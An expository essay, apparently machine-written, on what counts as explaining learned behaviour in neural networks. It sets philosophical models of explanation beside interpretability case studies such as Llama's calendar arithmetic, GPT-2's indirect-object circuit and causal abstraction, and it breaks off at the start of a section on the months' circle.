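# What counts as an explanation of learned model behaviour in interpretability research

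## What there is to explain in a trained network, and what philosophers mean by explanation

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks come to behave as they do. Researchers offer several kinds of explanation. A mechanistic account describes the network's working parts and what each of them does. A statistical account derives a regularity in the model from regularities in its training data. An optimality account shows that the behaviour is the best solution to a stated problem under stated constraints. People who work on one kind sometimes doubt that another explains anything. Philosophers of science have been having this argument since the 1940s, over what separates an explanation from an accurate description or a good prediction.

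### Inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model takes in text split into words or fragments of words (tokens) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each token is first converted to a list of numbers, its embedding, and a series of layers then each add to the numbers in that list. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, which vary with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

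Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main components, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the last word of a question can copy information from the word "November" earlier in the text. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and adds the result to the running list. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights.

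Those eight billion values start out random, and training adjusts them. The network makes predictions on real text, and a quantity called the loss measures the error. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is therefore near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical work on interpretability, points out that the creators of such a system specify only how it learns to make predictions.

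Llama's weights are public, so a very patient person could work out on paper what it outputs for any prompt. That calculation would not by itself explain the output, partly because it is so long. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, and Beisbart and Räz count deep networks among the examples. They add that scientists who have all the parameters still cannot easily match the activity of the neurons to features people recognise in the data. Even someone who could follow every step would have a complete and correct record of billions of multiplications without knowing which of them mattered to the answer, or whether the output for the next prompt would depend on the same ones.

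Philosophers have long held that a set of claims can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes a species accurately without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether a full list of a network's weights explains its outputs. Erasmus and colleagues, whose argument Beisbart and Räz discuss, hold that a network is a causal system and its weights already supply a causal explanation of each output. On their view, this explanation is hard to understand, and interpretation makes it easier. Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists who try to interpret a model want to understand the model itself, not to clarify an explanation they already have. The dispute is partly about what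 the word "explanation" means. On either view, researchers need something much smaller than the weights, and the argument about standards concerns what that smaller thing has to do.

### Four questions about one answer

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Five months after November is:" as an example. The answer is April, because November is month 11, adding 5 gives 16, and subtracting 12 leaves 4. The explanandum, as philosophers call the thing to be explained, is that a model trained to continue text gets many such sums right, not just that it gets one right.

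An explanandum can also be a structure inside the network or a change during training. In a well-known example of internal structure, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the activations for the twelve months lie in a circle, in calendar order, in several language models.

There are at least four things to ask here:

- How does the network compute the answer?
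- What in the training data gave rise to the behaviour, or to the structure behind it?
- Why did training arrive at this solution and not another that would also have worked?
- Will the behaviour hold on new inputs?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "five months after November" by adding the two numbers as ordinary numbers, at around layer 18, and that later layers turn the sum into a month. It does not start at November and rotate five twelfths of the way round, as the circle suggests it might. They showed this by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. When they copied from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. The circle is present throughout at the position of the month's name, but at the final position, where the adding happens,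 it cannot be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of that layer's share of the adding, and the same neurons are used for weekdays, hours and bare numbers.

None of this explains the circle itself. Karkada and colleagues look for an explanation in the text. How often two months appear near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, so March and May co-occur about as often as August and October. They prove that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle in simple word-embedding models, and the predicted shape also matches their measurements in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to many other kinds of symmetry, with the months as the special case of a cycle of twelve.

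Explaining the circular arrangement of the months doesn't explain how a model does month sums. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also arranges the months in a circle, but Engels and colleagues report that it got 10 of 144 month sums right, when random guessing among the twelve months would get 12 on average.

It is harder to say why Llama adds and converts when it could have rotated. Small transformers trained only on sums that wrap around learn to compute with periodic representations suited to the cycle, so the architecture can learn a solution of that sort. The reason may be that ordinary addition is far more common in text than calendar arithmetic, and that reusing an existing mechanism requires little extra learning, but this is only a guess. To support it, someone would have to compare the solution that training produced with the alternatives it did not produce. Neither a complete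 diagram of Llama's circuitry nor a complete table of word counts would contain that comparison.

The differences start to matter on new inputs, where knowing how the computation works gives some idea of where it will fail. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for months up to 24 ahead. Accuracy fell from 100% when the sum was 12 or below to 55% when it passed 12 and the answer wrapped round into another year. For prompts with a sum of 16, including the November case, it was 75%. A model that rotated round a circle should show no such drop, because December and January are next to each other on the circle like any other consecutive months. A model that adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards can fail at the conversion, and many of the failures occur there. On prompts the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, patching exposed the correct sum (here 30)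 in 63% of trials.

It does not settle how far the behaviour extends. Engels and colleagues had found that the slightly earlier Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month sums correctly with offsets of up to twelve months, while Feucht and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B over the same range. The two studies used different model versions and prompt wordings, and either might explain the gap. A claim that a model "can do calendar arithmetic" needs to specify a range.

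### Philosophical models of explanation

Modern discussion of explanation begins with Carl Hempel. On his deductive-nomological model, an explanation is an argument that deduces the explanandum (the thing to be explained) from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can deduce Mars's position at a later date from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. On this view, explaining an event means showing that we should have expected it. Where the laws are statistical, Hempel required only that the premises make the event highly probable.

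The work on the months' circle has this form, since it states a symmetry and derives a geometry from it. It also faces the standard worries about Hempel's model, one of which is what counts as a law. In Hempel's example, it may be true that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, but this cannot explain why any member is bald, because the generalisation is an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no criterion for telling laws from accidents has won general agreement, and it is not obvious whether a regularity in the way people write about months is a law or an accident.

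Another worry is that a derivation need not explain what it derives. One can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but these do not explain why the pole is that tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this case to distinguish prediction from explanation. The problem is acute for networks, because running a network on a prompt already derives the output from the weights and the input. If derivation were enough, nothing would be left to explain.

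Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance model (1971) drops the requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. Instead, an explanation lists the factors relevant to the outcome, with their probabilities. Within a class A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Salmon's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) retells, is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This outcome can be derived from a true generalisation about men who take the pill. But its probability is the same without the pills, so they do not explain why he didn't become pregnant.

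This kind of relevance is still only correlation. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, and it stops being relevant only if the analysis includes air pressure. Salmon later turned to causal processes. Räz has connected Salmon's earlier model with a theory of why neural networks generalise, a topic that belongs with statistical accounts.

Around the turn of the century, a group now called the new mechanists moved the discussion to biology, where few laws hold without exception. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. On this account, explaining a nerve impulse means describing the cell membrane, its ion channels, and the order in which the channels open and close. The organisation matters as much as the parts, just as a clock needs its gears in the right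 arrangement to keep time.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of such explanation. An etiological explanation describes how something came to be, and a constitutive explanation describes what inside it makes it work. How Llama adds is a constitutive question, while what in the data gave rise to the circle is an etiological one, though a derivation from word counts explains little about the training steps in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) holds that the branch of the field that studies networks' internal parts is "mechanistic" in the new mechanists' sense.

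Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Carl Craver regards even the celebrated Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch", because it gave the ion channels a role without specifying the molecules that open and close them. His critics reply that omitting detail can improve an explanation. By Craver's standard, "it adds, then converts to a month" is also a sketch, because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the network does the conversion.

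James Woodward's interventionist theory gives a test for causal claims of this kind. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E only through C. On this view, a good explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", such as whether the model would output May if its internal sum were changed from 16 to 17.

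Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, a freedom biologists do not have, and this partly explains why Woodward's vocabulary suits the field so well. His theory also allows for generalisations that hold only within limits, and he calls the range of interventions over which a generalisation holds its range of invariance. Hooke's law, for example, describes how a spring responds to stretching until it is stretched too far. An account of a network may pass its tests on 144 prompts, but it too has a range of invariance, and usually nobody knows where that range ends.

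Explanations by optimality start from a system's function. Biologists can explain much about wings from the aerodynamic requirements of flight and the pressures of evolution, before they study the muscles. Cognitive scientists reason similarly about people when they ask what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same evidence, an approach called rational analysis.

Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Michael Strevens holds that all explanations work by conveying causal information, even those that appear not to. Robert Batterman and Marc Lange, among others, think some explanations don't rely on causal information. A common example comes from physics. Magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, and physicists explain this by showing that their microscopic differences don't affect this behaviour. The symmetry argument about months is somewhat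 similar, since it predicts a circle in both simple word embeddings and large language models, whatever their internal workings.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how the physical system realises them, which for a network means its neurons and weights. In the November case, the computational level would cover addition that wraps round at twelve, the algorithmic level the procedure of adding and then converting, and the implementation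 level the 28 neurons in layer 18.

That description of the computational level is open to challenge. Llama was initially trained to predict the next token, not to do calendar arithmetic. Ku and colleagues start from this objective because, they argue, it is the one thing about these systems that people wrote down themselves. This leads to the testable prediction that a model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. An analysis that treated the task as counting would not have predicted this gap.

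Marr's levels are harder to separate than they look. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some work in cognitive science applies optimality reasoning to the algorithm itself by asking which procedure a reasoner with limited resources ought to use. Marr thought the computational level was largely independent of the hardware, but others have since insisted that one cannot judge a computational explanation without looking at the underlying mechanism. His scheme also has no separate level for history. One can ask at each of the three levels what the training text contained and how it affected the weights.

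One could conclude that each kind of account answers a different question, so accounts of different kinds never conflict. Beisbart and Räz lean towards this view when they suggest that explanatory questions about machine learning may be diverse and demand different kinds of explanation, and Williams and colleagues defend a pluralism in which different models serve different aims. On this view, the group that explained the circle and the group that explained the sum have no disagreement.

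But an answer to one question often implies something about another. Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on the circle changed the model's answers, and took the circles to be the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues call rotation the natural hypothesis given the geometry, but report that Llama-3.1-8B does the adding elsewhere and in base ten. A deeper disagreement is about what explaining requires. Someone who thinks that only parts and causes explain will treat the symmetry argument as useful background, while someone who thinks that explaining means deriving will see the list of 28 neurons as more cataloguing, like another entry in the bird guide. The November example is compatible with both views.

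## Mechanistic accounts: parts of the network and what they cause

One argument for explaining a behaviour by the network's parts is that it helps people predict and change what the network does. Two networks can give the same answers on every prompt anyone has tried, but compute them differently and then give different answers on the next prompt. More testing will not settle which network a researcher has, because nobody can test every input. But someone who knows what each part does and how the parts connect can work out what the network will do with an unfamiliar input, and which part to change if the result would be bad. People can't work this out from a pattern in the training text or a proof about the best possible answer, because the trained network might not follow the pattern or give the best answer.

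Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose studying the internal organisation of a trained network as biologists study organisms, because nobody planned it. Biologists break a capacity down into simpler functions (decomposition), find the part that performs each function (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same programme to deep networks and borrows the motto "explaining why by explaining how" from two of the new mechanists.

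Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and traced their inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Edge detectors feed into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. To check that the neurons weren't just responding to a few familiar curved objects, the group showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. One member then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the description, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This match counts for more than it normally would because the group had read the method off the original's weights. Otherwise, it would show only that the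 described method is one way to get the responses.

Another example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that marks influential parts of an image would highlight the label, but would not explain why it affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed it. They accept that such research may take much more time and labour than applying a standard explanation tool.

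### A definition, and a trivial explanation that meets it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition. An explanation of a network is mechanistic if it has four properties:

- It is model-level. It concerns the network that outputs the probabilities, and leaves aside the software around it, such as the sampling method, external tools or a written chain of reasoning.
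- It is ontic, which means that the things it names are real. Someone might say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This has the form of a causal story, but there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" names real things but leaves out the steps.
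- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The causal-mechanistic condition excludes explanations by correlation, by purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") and by general law ("metals expand when heated"). By this standard, neither the derivation of the months' circle from word counts nor a proof that a model behaves optimally would count as mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think that explanations outside the definition can be useful, including as a starting point for mechanistic work.

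The condition that the parts be real is the hardest to apply. The designers of a network specify its neurons and layers, but researchers have to infer the "features" they describe, much as physicists inferred subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were nowhere near the truth. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at one layer after another, it would be a strange coincidence if it did not roughly describe what the network does. The argument depends on how demanding the predictions are, and they concede that the tests researchers run may be too weak to support the conclusion.

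An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if, over a stated set of inputs, the intermediate values it gives for each layer are also close to the model's activations there. For example, "rotate five twelfths of the way round the circle" and "add, then convert to a month" both give April as the month five months after November, but patching supported only the adding account as a description of what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B.

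A complete record of the computation meets all four conditions for every network and every prompt. It concerns the model, its entries are real activations, each step leads to the next without a gap, and anyone can check it by running the network again. Its explanatory faithfulness is perfect, since its intermediate values are the activations themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that a given input produces a given output. They do not think it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the November sum, it would include the 28 adding neurons without distinguishing them from the rest.

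The definition separates mechanistic explanations from other kinds but does not separate good ones from bad ones. The full record lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Brevity is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose, because guaranteeing a model's safety requires more precision than roughly steering it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the other virtues of a good explanation to separate work.

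### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt at a mechanistic account of a language model's behaviour. It studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is John, the subject. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates.

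The main measure was the logit difference between the two names. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure:

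- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They detect that the name has occurred before and pass on the position of the first occurrence. Induction heads do the same job by another route, using information that previous token heads have stored at the word after the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "John".
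- Name mover heads, also at the end, attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.
- Backup name mover heads mostly start copying the name only when researchers disable the regular name movers.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced one head's activation, along a single route out of that head, with the activation it produced on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that route carried information the task needed. They then tested the proposed roles separately. For the three name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name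 was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each activation with its mean over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names. This mean ablation keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. They did not use the simplest form of ablation, which sets activations to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. They left the MLPs running, even though the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

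Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. Three tests use these quantities.

**Faithfulness** asks whether F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit has **completeness** if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contained two identical circuits, either of which could do the task alone. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness test removes the same set of components K from the circuit C and the model M, and requires F(C without K) to stay close to F(M without K) for every K inthe circuit. In the two-circuit case, removing the circuit that the researcher found would leave no components in the proposed explanation, but the model would still do the task. There were too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole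 classes of heads produced small gaps, but the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search for the worst sets, which found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

**Minimality** requires that every component be needed. For each component, there must be some set K of other components such that removing it along with K gives a noticeably different result from removing K alone. Every component met this criterion, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

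A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on faithfulness, but the completeness test showed that it was worse. Wang and colleagues also used their account to make a prediction. If the model tells the names apart by finding the repeated one, repeating Mary as well should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but they acknowledged that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

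### What a faithfulness score measures

Later work gives reason to be less confident in the 87% figure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in every such test, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the removed activation with, and at which words to replace it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the entire outputs of heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the method as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform.

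A circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The indirect-object circuit scores 0.956 with mean ablation but 0.644 with resample ablation, which takes the replacement activations from one other prompt at a time.

Their main concern is the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong, so a circuit's behaviour on them barely affects its average score. Under mean ablation, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest of the model's errors. The circuit therefore looks more like an account of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 small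 does it.

Errors tend to occur when the model only narrowly prefers one answer, so a small disturbance can change the result. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, and the gap remained. They also searched for heads that the circuit had left out. Adding 63 of them, each at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, with a loss of 0.41 percentage points on the prompts the model got right. The missing influences were therefore mostly in the attention heads, where the original study had looked, but its measure gave little reason to include them.

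The problem is worse when a program searches for circuits and keeps whichever scores highest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds cases where the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on prompts not used in the search.

### Causal abstraction

All of these scores compare outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that tests the steps between input and output. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a location in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the activations at the matching location.

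Suppose a network takes three numbers x, y and z and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first stores S = x + y at a location L, and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs the network again on a source input, (4, 5, 6), records the activations at L and copies them into L during the base run. This is an interchange intervention, a kind of patching in which the hypothesised algorithm predicts the exact result. If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 4 + 5 = 9 while z is still 3, so the output should be 12. If L held the total of all three numbers, the output would be 15. If the network did not use L, the output would stay at 6.

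An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't rule out others. The output would also be 12 if L held y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, while both alternatives predict 15. The definition therefore requires agreement on every pair of inputs. With whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. The network also has to keep z somewhere, and the researcher tests that location in the same way.

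Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, which means training a small separate model to read a value from a network's activations. A probe might read z from L even if nothing later in the network used it. In that case, interchange interventions would show that z at L makes no difference to the answer.

They tried the method on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time and partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and showed no sign of that structure.

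Real networks usually match an algorithm only partially. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, measures the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the three-number sum, this time with GPT-2 small and numbers from 1 to 10. It scores five candidate algorithms at each layer, in which the network has added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. The task illustrates the problems that arise when an algorithm fits only part of what a network does.

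*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the method with Woodward's theory of causal explanation. On this view, saying that a system computes something is making a causal claim about it. The algorithm specifies which changes matter, and researchers test whether it is right by intervening on the network. This makes explanatory faithfulness largely testable, at least for the variables a researcher has thought to include. Researchers disagree about how much a successful test proves when it took a long search to find suitable locations in the network.

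### From a readable signal to an organised mechanism

A study that stops short of a full causal abstraction can still establish something, and it helps to be exact about what. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and they separate several claims that are easy to run together. For the location L in the adding network, the claims would be these:

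1. The sum x + y is decodable at L. A probe can read it, though the network may ignore it.
2. The network uses this information. Removing or changing it alters what happens downstream.
3. L is causally relevant to the behaviour. Intervening on it changes the answers.
4. L has a known role. Experiments have ruled out other accounts of what it does, such as storing y + z.
5. L belongs to an organised whole. Researchers know which components it depends on, which depend on it, and how together they produce the sum.

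Neuroscientists have found the same gaps. They can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Work on mice shows why organisation needs its own experiments. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a region in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. Either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by studying one half alone.

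Hu and colleagues add that every one of these claims depends on the measurement method, as the faithfulness scores show. They also say that researchers who have an organised account should check what stays the same across training runs or model sizes, because the algorithm may persist even when different components carry it out. They do not expect a single study to cover every step or to take the steps in order.

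Many inferences from an attention head's causal relevance to its role are doubtful, because ablating the head also changes how the rest of the network behaves. The effect can therefore be larger than the head's own contribution. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one song region stops the bird from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage there recover, which suggests that the sudden silencing also disrupted other regions.

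Ablating part of a language model often has less effect than expected. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, they expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, with the change in that score after ablation. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

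Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It is incomplete and varies greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overshoots, so that the model does better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it comes from normalisation, a step in which the network divides its running list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. If a head was pushing in the same direction as other components, removing it reduces that size, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left, without any other component taking over the head's job.

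The overall effect of removing the name movers can be misleading. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after their removal to two negative heads. These heads reduce the score of a name that earlier heads have already favoured, so they have less to reduce once the name movers are gone. The backup heads compensate differently, by starting to copy the name. The 5% drop reflects both mechanisms, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the name movers hardly mattered or that other heads duplicated them exactly.

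Restoring an activation is another common test, and it has its own weakness. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined attention heads in three models with seven or eight billion weights, on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out dates. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on sums with clock times, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. The heads' activations contained readable information about the task. When Quirke disabled the leading head and then restored its normal activation across the prompt, 82% of the damage disappeared. A researcher could easily have concluded from these results that this head determines which operation the model performs.

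If the head carried the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338. The head was carrying something general about the context, so the claim that it carried the instruction to add failed the test. None of the heads that Quirke reports testing this way passed.

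Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method can also miss things. Inserting an instruction known to work raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but the same instruction never overrode an explicit request to do the opposite. The models may therefore store the choice of operation in a form the test cannot move, or outside the attention heads. The more favourable result from patching month sums in Llama-3.1-8B is good evidence that the copied activations hold a number the model can use elsewhere, but it does not show how the model selects addition.

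## Statistical accounts: structure inherited from the training data

GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all represent the twelve months in a circle. Four different companies trained these models, and even word-embedding models, which have no attention heads, arrange the months this way. Describing how each model stores the months would not explain why they all arrange them the same way. A statistical account derives the circle from the human-written text the models have in common, where April appears near March more often than near September.

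We have good reason to call such a derivation an explanation. The text existed first and the model was trained on it, so the derivation runs from cause to effect, unlike the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow. If the derivation is correct, we can also use it to work out what a model trained on different text would have been like. Woodward thinks an explanation should let us answer questions of this kind.

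### Salmon's partitions and the information bottleneck

Räz makes a very general argument of this kind in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance* (2020, final version 2022), building on Salmon's statistical relevance model. In that model, we find the relevant factors by dividing cases into groups. If another factor changes the probability of the outcome within a group, we divide that group again. If two groups have the same probabilities, we merge them, because the difference between them was irrelevant. The partition is homogeneous when no relevant factor is left to divide by.

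Räz proves that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic T(x) is any summary of the data x. It is sufficient for predicting Y if P(Y | x) = P(Y | T(x)) for every x, so that someone who knows the summary would learn nothing more about Y from the full data. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is the coarsest one. For example, let x be a prompt and Y the next word. If people always did the arithmetic correctly, "April" would follow both "Five months after November is" and "One month after March is", so a minimal sufficient statistic would give the two prompts the same value.

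Real data rarely allow a summary that is both exact and short, so the information bottleneck method trades accuracy against brevity. It represents the input X by a summary T chosen to minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where Y is the quantity to be predicted. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets how much accurate prediction matters compared with brevity. If deep networks implicitly solve this problem, we can explain why a network treats two inputs alike by showing that the difference between them hardly matters for predicting Y. Räz calls this kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and sub-causal", where "sub-causal" reflects that statistical relevance is weaker than causation.

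Researchers dispute the premise about networks, though the theorem about partitions is secure. Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 bottleneck theory of deep learning predicts that a network's layers first gain information about the output and then, in a longer compression phase, lose information about the input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the dispute that followed. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks that use ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero. A year later, Gabrié and colleagues found that such networks can compress if the task mixes relevant and irrelevant information. The dispute is partly due to the difficulty of measuring compression. A network computes its activations from the input by a fixed rule, so in theory they may lose no information, and the measured loss depends on how researchers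 round the activations or add noise to them.

The evidence from language models is mixed too. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion weights went through both phases and approached the theoretical limit on compression, while smaller models gained information about the output but did not approach the limit. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck. Transformer design tends to work against such convergence, because each layer adds to a running list of numbers and leaves the earlier contents in place. Räz's explanation therefore applies only to networks shown to compress in this way.

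Even for those networks, it would not explain the circle. A reversible change of code doesn't alter mutual information, so the twelve months carry as much information in a circle as they do in a line or at unrelated points. The shape has to come from more specific facts about the text and about how models turn it into numbers.

### Why the months form a circle

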